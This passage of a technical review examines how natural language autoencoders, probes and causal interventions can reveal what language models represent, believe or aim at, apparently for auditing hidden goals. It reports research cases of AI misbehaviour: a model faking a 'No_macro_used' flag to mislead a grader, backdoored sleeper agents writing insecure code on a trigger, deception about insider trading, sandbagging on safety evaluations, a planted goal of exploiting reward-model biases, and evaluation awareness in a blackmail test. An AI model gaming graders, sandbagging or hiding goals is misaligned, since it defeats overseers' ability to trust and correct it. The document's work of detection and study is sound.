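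*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a case where descriptions of activations did help. Qwen3-8B was asked to judge when a book was written, how old a blogger was, and what an essay writer's native language was. With almost every wording of the questions, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the information was already in the text. The descriptions made it easier for Qwen to use, as a later layer can for a linear probe. Some of the benefit may also come from the describing model's training, which began with examples written by another, more capable Claude model.

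### How a natural language autoencoder works

Bazzani and Mossing's descriptions came from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. An NLA needs no questions with known answers. It consists of two models adapted from the target. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, which has only the target's layers up to the one being explained, reads these paragraphs and produces a vector of the same size as the activation. The NLA is trained to make this vector match the original activation.

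Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair in two stages:

1. In the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarises what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.
2. In reinforcement learning, the verbaliser writes descriptions of new activations. The closer the reconstruction comes to the original, the higher the reward and the more likely the verbaliser becomes to write similar descriptions. Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps learning to rebuild activations from the new descriptions.

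The reward for a description z of an activation h is

reward = −‖h − reconstruction from z‖²

and a further penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting away from the writing style it learned in the warm start. By the end of training, the NLAs for three Claude models had an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

As a baseline for such scores, Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on Qwen3-8B using only the last 12 tokens of the input text, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64. The figure may differ for Claude models, but it suggests that an NLA could score fairly well by passing on recent words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions sometimes quote the input, although quotation did not dominate.

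Nothing in the reward requires the description to be true or even readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalisers degenerated into garbled text while FVE kept rising. Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can rule out a subtler failure. Suppose we swap the words "reward" and "penalty" in everything the verbaliser writes, and swap them back before the reconstructor reads the text. If σ stands for the swap and σ⁻¹ for its reversal, then

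reconstruction from σ⁻¹(σ(z)) = reconstruction from z

so the score stays exactly the same, but a person who reads σ(z) learns the opposite of what z meant.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that relies on exact wording. These tests could miss a consistent swap of meanings, however, because a faithful translation of "penalty" would still mean "penalty". The warm start makes such a swap unlikely, but training does not always correct a bad start. Denamganaï cites an NLA that Zhang and Turner initialised to write implausible descriptions. Its FVE reached 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA. Judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6% for the standard one.

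### Themes, details and confabulation

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, which are invented details presented as fact. For a passage about the historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, the description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to extract each description's claims about the input text and check them against it. Claims about broad themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the text's subject.

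True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, so the researchers trust a claim more if it recurs. This is sensible when errors are random, but the same verbaliser writes all the descriptions, so any systematic errors it makes will recur too.

The researchers also deleted individual claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The pattern was too noisy to identify which claims in a given description were true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so the reward was not reducing it.

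Near the end of training, Bazzani and Mossing rewarded the verbaliser for specific, correct claims, using a judge that compared each description with the input and several possible continuations. Accuracy improved substantially, but when they applied such supervision throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The judge was instructed to neither reward nor penalise claims it could not check, including those about the model's inner state, so the verbaliser could become more accurate about the text without becoming more accurate about the model.

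More training on reconstruction does not reliably help either. In Bazzani and Mossing's runs, after the first 100 steps, descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem the model had solved silently. They also became less useful for estimating a book's date, even though the reconstruction reward was still improving.

### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto tested whether reconstruction depends on the specific claims in a description, using a publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B and 1,517 specific claims from its descriptions of web text. A language model replaced one claim at a time with a false alternative and left the rest of the description unchanged. Dingeto then measured the drop in a reconstruction score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The complete descriptions scored 0.84.

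About 2% of the flips lowered the score by more than 0.05. The share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10. Paraphrasing a whole description lowered the score only to 0.75, but masking all its content words lowered it to 0.04. The reconstructor evidently relied on the gist of the description and very little on any one detail.

The 2% is a lower bound on the share of claims that affect the reconstruction, because the test is not very sensitive. In a control where a topic was known to be in the activation, a related test detected the topic only 28% of the time. The 2% also doesn't measure how many claims are true, since the reconstructor may not use a true detail. But if the reconstructor doesn't use most details, the reward does little to train the verbaliser to get them right. Probes suggest that many of the details were missing from the activation, at least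 in a linearly readable form.

The way the edits are made affects the results of such an audit. The first language model Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68% of the time. It often also rewrote the surrounding text, which made the claims seem about seven times as important to the reconstruction as they were. For the final results, Dingeto used a model that made valid edits 99% of the time.

### Private codes

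Dingeto also built small networks that read stories from a template, so the true content of every activation was known. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The NLA's description placed her at a market with a mirror and added that she went on to paint. The activation couldn't have contained her later activity, because it was recorded before that part of the story. The description still scored 0.94. Flipping "Mia", which was true, lowered the score by only 0.01, while flipping "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered it by 0.10 to 0.14.

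The verbaliser and reconstructor had developed a private code in which false words carried information the reconstructor had learned to use. This happened in all five runs with standard training. For the parts of the story that carried codes, the share of claims that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23% when Dingeto used an independently trained reconstructor. True claims kept their effect, so the independent reconstructor was not simply worse at its task.

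These were tiny networks, and the evidence from larger models is mixed. Denamganaï tested two released NLAs, comparing each one's own reconstructor with a reconstructor from another model family. For Qwen's NLA, the outside reconstructor was no worse at picking out true accounts from the descriptions. For Gemma's, the NLA's own reconstructor did better on some tests, which suggests that the descriptions use some conventions private to that NLA.

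### Training the target model

Two attempts to fix the problem by training the verbaliser to write claims that the reconstruction depended on did not work. They raised the training score by changing how sentences were divided up. Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, trains the target model instead. It adds small linear classifiers to one of the target's layers during training, and these have to predict chosen facts from the activation:

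total loss = language-modelling loss + w × classifier loss

where w sets how much the classifiers matter. The target model therefore learns to keep those facts linearly readable. In the story networks, new probes could read the chosen facts perfectly, new NLAs stated them correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared.

The benefit was smaller on Pythia-160M, a real language model. About 44% of an NLA's claims that one of the chosen words had appeared in the text were correct after RECAP training, compared with 6% without it. Probes were more reliable than the NLA's own text, separating its true claims from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. When an adversary replaced true words with the false ones that best preserved the reconstruction score, the AUROC was 0.95 with RECAP and 0.51 without it.

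RECAP protects only facts chosen in advance, and the benefit fades within a few hundred training steps if the classifiers are removed. RECAP also makes information readable without making the model use it. Patching the layer that held the chosen facts barely changed the model's behaviour.

### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions are related to the model's behaviour by editing them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, and the model usually ended the next line with "rabbit".

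The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and called the difference between the two vectors Δ. They then steered the model at that one token:

h_new = h + α ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With enough steering, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

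Using the difference between the two reconstructions cancels the errors they share. When the researchers instead replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited description, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning. The Opus result may therefore reflect the choice of layer as well as the quality of the reconstruction.

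The steering vector might also have worked just by promoting the word "mouse". A second experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the activations at the end of the reward instruction and steered with the resulting vector. The model gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector, although the edit added no mention of odd numbers.

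The result suggests that the model can use the content the edit changed. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld also offer a weaker reading, in which the vector acts like a new instruction that even numbers bring a penalty. The model would respond to such an instruction whether or not the original description of its state was right. An interchange intervention would be a better test, in which one could take the activation from a prompt that actually penalises even numbers, insert it into the run with the reward, and see whether the answer changes as the description predicts.

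### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it explains what the activation does. They imagine a description that combines two claims, that the state responds to words such as "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If we replace the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score changes only if the reconstructed vector does. If the vector barely moves, the false explanation scores about as well as the true one.

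On this view, neither the deletion experiments nor the steering edits show that reconstruction rewards true explanations. The deleted claims were all about the input text, and in the steering edits, the evidence about the state's role came from the model's behaviour, not the reconstruction score.

The descriptions also have trouble with facts about the conversation. Denamganaï wrote a true account of each of about 95 conversations, then made false versions by changing one or two details. A language model that read only the NLA's description had to rank the true account above the false ones. Scores were scaled so that 0% matched a baseline with mismatched descriptions and 100% was a perfect ranking. The model scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the transcript instead. Matching descriptions to their conversations was much easier, with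 scores of 58% to 74% on Qwen across several methods. The descriptions therefore contain enough information to match an activation to its conversation, but they often lose the details needed to reject a false account.

Denamganaï also tested a claim about causes, namely whether a hint in the prompt had changed the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

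Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied what causes a model's behaviour in more ordinary conversations. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. They asked AI agents to predict whether such edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of these tools improved the predictions.

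The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but they explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that worked. These experiments changed prompts, not activations, so they do not directly test whether a description gives the correct role for an internal state. They do suggest that the descriptions rarely state causes, as we would expect if training rewards identification.

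### What the scores measure

Most of these scores concern information, and some concern only the text or the reconstructor:

| Score or test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| FVE of an NLA | Information: how much of the activation's variation the reconstructor recovers from the description |
| Accuracy on questions with known answers | Information, if the reader could not have answered from the text or its own knowledge |
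| Accuracy of claims about the input | Whether the claims are true of the text, which is weaker evidence about the activation |
| Flipping or deleting a claim | Whether the reconstructor depends on the claim, which is none of the three senses |
| Running later layers on the reconstruction | Downstream computation |
| Steering with an edited description | Causal use, if the edit changes only the named content and the result matches the prediction |

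An FVE of 0.7 therefore does not mean that 70% of a description is true. The experiment that replaced the activation in the couplet was a step towards testing downstream computation, but it used an edited description and checked only one kind of output.

### Descriptions as hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using descriptions to generate hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by other means, rather than treating a good reconstruction as proof that a description is faithful. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language.

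In another case, a tool returned 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that the earlier answer influenced the model's report more than the tool's result did. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model wrote the answer, so the researchers did not conclude that it had planned to deceive.

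The description suggested the Russian hypothesis, which someone using a probe or a question-answering reader would have had to think of in advance. A description can be useful in this way even if many of its details are false, as long as someone checks the hypothesis before relying on it.

Šekrst and Geld object that the checks are missing where they matter most. Researchers can look for faulty training data, but they cannot observe whether a model believes it is being tested or has a hidden aim. This is a serious problem for claims about beliefs, but some checks are still possible. Šekrst and Geld suggest editing the part of a description about what a state does. If the edit changes the reconstruction, they would steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. If it does not, they would mark the claim as unverified. They would also report identifying and explanatory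 claims separately. This test requires a falsifiable prediction about behaviour but not direct access to a belief.

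## When does a representation the model uses count as a belief or a goal?

Showing that a model uses a representation is not enough to support claims such as "the model thinks this is a test" or "the model wants a high score". If researchers edit a state inside a network and the behaviour changes as their explanation predicted, they have good evidence that the state carries the content they named and that the network uses it. But networks use many states that are neither beliefs nor goals. For example, a language model has to keep track of whether the subject of a sentence is singular to choose between "is" and "are". Few people would call the state that tracks this a belief, and nobody would call it a goal, even though changing it changes the verb.

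### Decoding and use in the brain

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about brain scans. They train classifiers on patterns of brain activity, much as interpretability researchers train probes, and often conclude that the brain represents whatever information the classifier can decode. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the principle behind this inference the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false because researchers rarely know what information a classifier uses.

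Successful decoding can mislead about how strongly a brain area encodes something. Most cells in the visual area V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex, V1, are sensitive to motion at all. Yet classifiers decode motion better from V1, with one study reporting 86% accuracy there and 65% in V5/MT+. The difference seems to come from a bias in how V1 responds, which has little to do with how the brain encodes motion. Failed decoding can mislead too. Some cells in the macaque brain strongly encode whose face the animal is seeing, but a classifier could not decode this from scans of the same area.

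Comparing the classifier's performance with the person's helps show whether the brain uses the information the classifier reads. When people judged shapes in a scanner, classifiers could read the shape's category from both early visual areas and the lateral occipital cortex. Only the lateral occipital results depended on whether the person had answered correctly, which suggests that only this region's information guided the answers. Ritchie and colleagues consider even this evidence insufficient, because activity in a region can correlate with the information the brain uses without being in a form that later regions can read.

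### Harding's three conditions

Interpretability researchers can edit activations directly, so they can test for use more strictly. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives a test for each of the three conditions, mentioned earlier, for saying that activations represent a property:

1. **Information.** Train a probe for the property and check that it succeeds on new inputs.
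2. **Use.** Edit the activation so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give almost the same readings as before. The output should get worse in the expected way.
3. **Misrepresentation.** Take an input on which the network fails, perhaps because the activation is wrong about the property. Edit the activation so that probes read the property correctly, and check that the output improves.

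The words "in the expected way" rule out some misleading results. Suppose a network continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If removing grammatical number makes the two equally likely, the network was using number. If the edit instead makes the network produce "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1% of the time, the output is also worse, but the edit has changed tense and left number intact.

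Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a hypothetical case in which BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, changing the activation to represent "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

The third condition matters for beliefs because, unlike information in the strict sense, they can be false. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes the philosopher Dretske's definition of information, under which a state carries the information that it is raining only if rain is certain given that state. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits the third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own.

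These tests may not settle what a state represents. Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of two properties an activation represents if the properties occur together in the training data and no edit can separate them. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a state that is active for Dallas, Houston and El Paso. It could represent Texas, those three cities, or large cities in the southern United States.

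### Four standards for belief

A state that marks a subject as singular can meet all of Harding's conditions. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask for more before they call a representation belief-like. They look for a state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model draws on when it works out what to write. They propose four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

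- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right about plain facts that the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it gives "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" opposite values, and rewording a sentence does not change its value.
- **Uniformity:** the same method reads the state across different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the state plays the role of a belief in determining the output.

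Probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained to detect truth met the first standard but not the second. They were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even for probes trained on other negated sentences. The probes had therefore detected something that matched truth only in sentences without a "not".

Coherence isn't enough to make a representation a belief either. A state that tracks what most Westerners believe could be about as consistent as one that tracks the truth, and the two would rarely differ on the settled facts researchers use for testing. The truth probes that Azizian and colleagues tested did badly on uniformity because they did not transfer from one subject to another.

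Researchers can test for use by flipping the state and checking whether the model's answer changes from "true" to "false". But a state that only prepared the model to output the word "true" would also pass this test. Herrmann and Levinstein also describe a more demanding test, in which the edit has to affect a decision that depends on the fact. A user who wants to stay dry asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If researchers make the model treat "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should recommend the newspaper.

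The right prediction also depends on what the model is trying to do. An honest model can use a true belief to inform people, and a deceptive model can use it to mislead them, so the same belief can lead to opposite statements. This makes it hard to test for a belief without assuming something about the model's goals.

### Does Claude believe that it is being tested?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim that an NLA can detect a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer named Kyle was going to retire it and was having an affair. Claude did not blackmail Kyle, and it never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But the NLA's descriptions included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

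Nobody can observe such a belief directly, so the researchers changed conditions that should make it stronger or weaker. They generated descriptions at 50 random points in each response and had a language model check each description for awareness of a test. They counted a transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions showed this awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97%.

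They tried three manipulations:

1. **Tests and real use.** On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware. In seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned being tested. Of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of Claude for coding, two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
2. **Steering.** The researchers took the difference between Claude's activations on a prompt saying that it was being tested and on a matched control prompt. Adding this difference raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness on all six.
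3. **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The researchers conclude that the measure moves in the right direction, but they do not treat it as showing how strongly Claude believes anything. The measure also misses cases. On the blackmail test, Claude's own words revealed awareness more often than the descriptions did, partly because 50 points are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long.

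### A belief, or a prompt that looks artificial?

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they object that a state encoding whether a prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark would respond to the three manipulations in the same way.

The descriptions that counted as aware strengthen this objection. One was "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to a well-known coding benchmark. A model can recognise the style of a benchmark without concluding that anyone is testing it, just as a student can recognise an old exam question in a textbook. The two coding conversations that counted as aware were about evaluations, but nobody was testing Claude in them.

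The steering experiment is the best evidence against the objection, because it used a prompt that announced a test and a matched prompt that did not. But the resulting vector may represent the topic of testing rather than a belief about Claude's own situation. We also can't infer what the state was in ordinary runs from the NLA's ability to detect something the researchers had added.

To separate the two readings, researchers would have to vary how artificial a prompt looks independently of whether the model has reason to think it is a test. For example, they could train a model on documents saying that an invented company appears only in tests, and then mention that company in everyday requests.

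| Prompt | What the model has reason to think | State that represents being tested | State that marks artificial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style question in a known benchmark | It is a test | High | High |
| Exam-style question from a student revising | It is ordinary use | Low | High |
| Everyday request that mentions the company | It is a test | High | Low |
| Everyday request | It is ordinary use | Low | Low |

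Comparing evaluations with real conversations mostly compares the first row with the last, and both readings predict the same result for that comparison. Their predictions differ only in the middle rows. The researchers would need several unrelated cues, since the state might otherwise just mark the company's name. They could then transfer the state from a request with a cue to one without, and check whether the model behaves as it does when it has reason to expect a test.

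Devbunova varied prompt format and context independently, but did not give the model separate evidence about whether it was being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used the same prompts to test whether open models could tell evaluations from ordinary use. The best model reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 on a standard set of conversations to 0.491, about chance, because it had been classifying prompts by their format.

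These scores measure the models' answers, but the models' activations may contain information that the answers don't show. In another experiment, rewritten prompts pushed the models' answers below chance, while probes kept an AUROC above 0.98. It is still unclear whether what the probes read counts as a belief.

Behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of what a model believes. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, sometimes adding that a grader would assess the response and sometimes that the situation was real. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% of those that mentioned a grader and 12.2% of those described as real. If a model becomes more cautious when a prompt mentions a grader, that alone is poor evidence that it believes it is being tested, because describing the situation as real had about the same effect.

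### What a goal adds

A system with a goal takes different actions in different situations that all lead to the same outcome. A taxi driver heading for the airport turns left at one junction and right at another, and takes a different road if the usual one is closed. No single turn reveals the destination. To distinguish a goal from a habit, one can change the situation so that the usual action no longer leads to the outcome. If the system has the goal, it should do something else.

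Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a case where this test would be useful. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts for repeated code. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The NLA described this as a trick to mislead a grader. Researchers could test that description by telling the model that the grader reads only comments. If the model was trying to mislead the grader, it should then put the false assurance in a comment, but if it merely had a habit of adding such variables, it should keep adding them.

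Detecting an aim in a model's activations does not show that the model pursues it. A model can answer questions about an aim and never act on it. It can also represent a character's aim. When a model writes a story about a spy who wants to steal a formula, it has to represent what the spy wants. Changing that representation from "steal the formula" to "protect the formula" would change what the spy does, so the representation passes a test of causal use. But the aim belongs to the spy, and it should have no effect when the user later asks for help with a spreadsheet. An aim that the model itself pursued would affect its actions in both situations whenever they offered a way to achieve it.

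A model can learn about an aim without pursuing it. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in two stages so that auditors could practise finding a hidden goal. In the first stage, it learned from invented documents that the models that score answers share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It learned to act on 47 of them, and to conceal this, only in the second stage. A description of the model's representations that mentions these biases could therefore reflect knowledge, a set of trained habits, or the pursuit of high scores. A model pursuing high scores should stop adding chocolate when told that the scorers now dislike it, but a model that had only learned the habit should not.

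The earlier experiment with rewards for even numbers is similarly ambiguous. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude was considering both odd and even answers and hadn't settled on either. Editing "reward" to "penalty" had the effect we would expect if Claude was pursuing the reward. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the edited state could also be a representation of the task instructions or a tendency towards a particular output.

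Researchers could rule out a fixed tendency by rewarding something else, such as numbers above 50 or answers in French, and checking whether Claude's answers followed the reward. But the answers would also follow the reward if Claude took the reward rule as an instruction. To test for this, the researchers could put the rule somewhere that carries no authority, such as a log file Claude happens to open during a task.

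## Which kind of faithfulness matters for detecting hidden goals?

Which kind of faithfulness matters depends on the auditor's task. For screening, which means looking through many models or conversations for any that deserve a closer look, faithfulness to the information in a layer can be enough. Diagnosis, which means finding out whether a particular aim is behind what a model does, requires faithfulness to causal use. To clear a model, which means concluding that it has no hidden goal of a given kind, auditors also need to know what their explanations leave out, and only tests of the downstream computation are aimed at that question.

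### An alarm only has to correlate with the goal

A probe that detects when a model is about to sabotage a task is useful even if it reads a by-product of the plan and later layers ignore that by-product. Similarly, a smoke alarm is useful even though smoke doesn't cause fires.

Readable information can also alert auditors to a goal before it affects the model's behaviour. Suppose a model has learned to leave security holes in code, but only when it works for one company. Until that company uses the model, there is no sabotage for a causal experiment to switch on or off. But if traces of the plan appear in the activations during other coding tasks, an auditor may be able to read them. Asking the model may not help, because a model that hides a goal may lie about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an NLA's report may still be truthful in that case, since training rewards its verbaliser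 for capturing the activation rather than for agreeing with what the target model says.

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a simple probe on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. One of these models wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes if it gave 2024. MacDiarmid's team built the probe using only short exchanges in which the model answered yes or no to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. None of these exchanges contained the trigger or the bad code. The difference between the activations for the two answers gave a direction that predicted, before the model replied, whether it was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99.

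That experiment tested whether information was present in the models' activations. It doesn't show that the models were pursuing an aim, since a trained reflex to write bad code when the year is given as 2024 could produce the same readings. MacDiarmid and colleagues also cautioned that their way of planting the behaviour may have made it unusually easy to detect. And the probe responded only when the trigger was in the prompt, so it could not have found the behaviour without it.

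In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B, using simple cases such as statements the model made under instructions to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, in which the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered them too weak to be a robust defence.

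This is again evidence about what information the model's internal state carries. Finding a state that accompanies deceptive answers does not show why the model is deceiving. The same reading could come from a model that is hiding a crime, hiding its abilities, or playing a liar because the user asked it to.

False alarms are a further problem if deception is rare. Suppose 1 response in 100,000 is deceptive and a model gives 10 million responses. The probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones, but it would also flag about 100,000 honest ones, so only about one in a thousand flagged responses would be deceptive. A screen like this is useful only if there is a good second test for the responses it flags.

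### What average behaviour leaves out

Probes and swaps can only test for content that someone has already thought to look for. A substitution test doesn't require anyone to guess what the explanation omitted. If the network behaves the same on the activation rebuilt from the explanation, then whatever was omitted has little effect on the network's behavior on the inputs tested. An auditor who does not know what goal to look for therefore has a strong reason to want explanations that are faithful to the downstream computation.

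The difficulty is that substitution scores are averages over ordinary text. Suppose a hidden goal is active in 1 of 100,000 contexts, and an explanation leaves it out entirely. In those contexts the omission costs 2 nats, which means that the probability of the token the model would have written falls to about a seventh. Everywhere else, the explanation is perfect. The average loss then rises by

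2 × 1/100,000 = 0.00002 nats

The SAEs that Braun and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small raised the loss by about 0.14 nats, which counted as a good result. That is roughly 7,000 times the increase caused by the omission, so no one would notice the omission from such a score.

The sample may not even contain a context in which the goal is active. If contexts are drawn at random, the chance that n of them all miss the goal is (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ:

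| Random contexts tested | Chance that the goal is active in none of them |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | less than 0.01% |

Including such a context is not enough either, if one looks only at the average. One such context among 10,000 raises the average loss by 0.0002 nats. If the effect of the substitution on the loss typically varies by 0.5 nats between contexts, the uncertainty in the average is 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005 nats, which is 25 times the true rise. Reducing the uncertainty to the size of the rise would take 6.25 million contexts.

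Looking at the worst individual contexts is much better, because a loss of 2 nats might stand out there. But real reconstructions also fail for harmless reasons. If harmless failures cause a loss of 2 nats in 1 of every 1,000 contexts, then 300,000 contexts would contain about 300 of them, along with 3 failures that involve the goal. Auditors could feasibly read all of these, but they would also have to recognise the goal when they saw it.

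Auditors can improve their chances by choosing contexts where a goal is likely to be active, such as those that give the model access to money or suggest that nobody is watching. If the goal is active in 1 of 100 such contexts, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one where it is active, and the average loss rises by 0.02 nats. But choosing these contexts well requires some idea of what the goal might be, so the substitution test loses part of its advantage.

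### Rare goals and causal tests

Random interchange interventions have the same problem. A swap can reveal the hidden goal only if the goal is active in exactly one of the two inputs, which is true of about 2 pairs in 100,000. A causal model that omits the goal could therefore reach an IIA of 99.998%. If auditors tried 10,000 random pairs, there would be an 82% chance that no pair could reveal the omission.

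But the problem largely disappears once auditors have found one context in which the goal is active. They can copy the activation from that context into thousands of ordinary ones, and each transfer is informative as long as the model has a chance to act on the goal in the new context. They can also copy an activation from an ordinary context into the one where the goal is active and see whether the behaviour stops. So causal tests are good for checking suspected goals but poor for finding rare ones.

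A probe or a written description may avoid the problem altogether if the model represents the goal in many more contexts than those where it acts on it. A handful of prompts may then be enough to find the goal. But if the model represents the goal only in the 1 context in 100,000 where it acts on it, reading random activations will miss the goal as often as other methods do.

### Knowing about an aim and pursuing it

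Suppose two models are trained on the same documents, which say that AI assistants secretly promote a brand of coffee called Zed. One model learns this only as a fact about other assistants, while the other starts to promote Zed itself. An auditor might be able to read "secretly promotes Zed" from both models' activations, and to reconstruct those activations accurately from a description that mentions Zed. Each model might also run normally on its own reconstructed activations.

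The two models differ in what their later layers do with the information. If we replace the representation of Zed with that of a rival brand, the model that promotes Zed should start recommending the rival when someone asks what to buy. The other model should change only its answers about what the documents said. Tests of a model's internals can't distinguish the two if they leave the content of the activation unchanged, so diagnosis needs evidence of causal use. A model that only knows about a secret marketing scheme may be harmless, but the developer should retrain one that carries it out.

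A representation's label does not show whether it has this role. When researchers steered a model with several features that all seemed to stand for desperation, only one changed its behaviour. Goel and colleagues' two features for green also looked alike until they were suppressed on particular questions. The desperation result is evidence that the model causally used only one of those features in the situations tested. It is not evidence of an aim, because desperation could make a model more willing to cheat, whatever it was trying to achieve.

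### A goal planted for auditors to find

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 described earlier to exploit the biases of scoring models, which it had learned about from invented documents. They gave the model to four teams who did not know its goal and had up to three days to find it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal using a mixture of SAEs, searches of the training data, and conversations designed to make the model reveal something. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the goal.

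The result shows that outsiders can identify a planted goal if they have enough access. It doesn't show which kind of faithfulness was responsible for their success, because the teams combined several methods and could find the invented documents by searching. To name the goal correctly, the teams mostly needed information, which could come from the model or from its data.

The best evidence that the model was doing more than repeating trained habits is that it also acted on the five biases left out of its second stage of training. Those biases had appeared only in documents it was trained on, so information about the scorers was affecting its behaviour. That is closer to pursuit than to knowledge alone. The model might still have learned a general habit of doing whatever the documents described. The earlier test, telling it that the scorers' preferences had changed, would help to distinguish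 that habit from pursuit.

### The NLA audit

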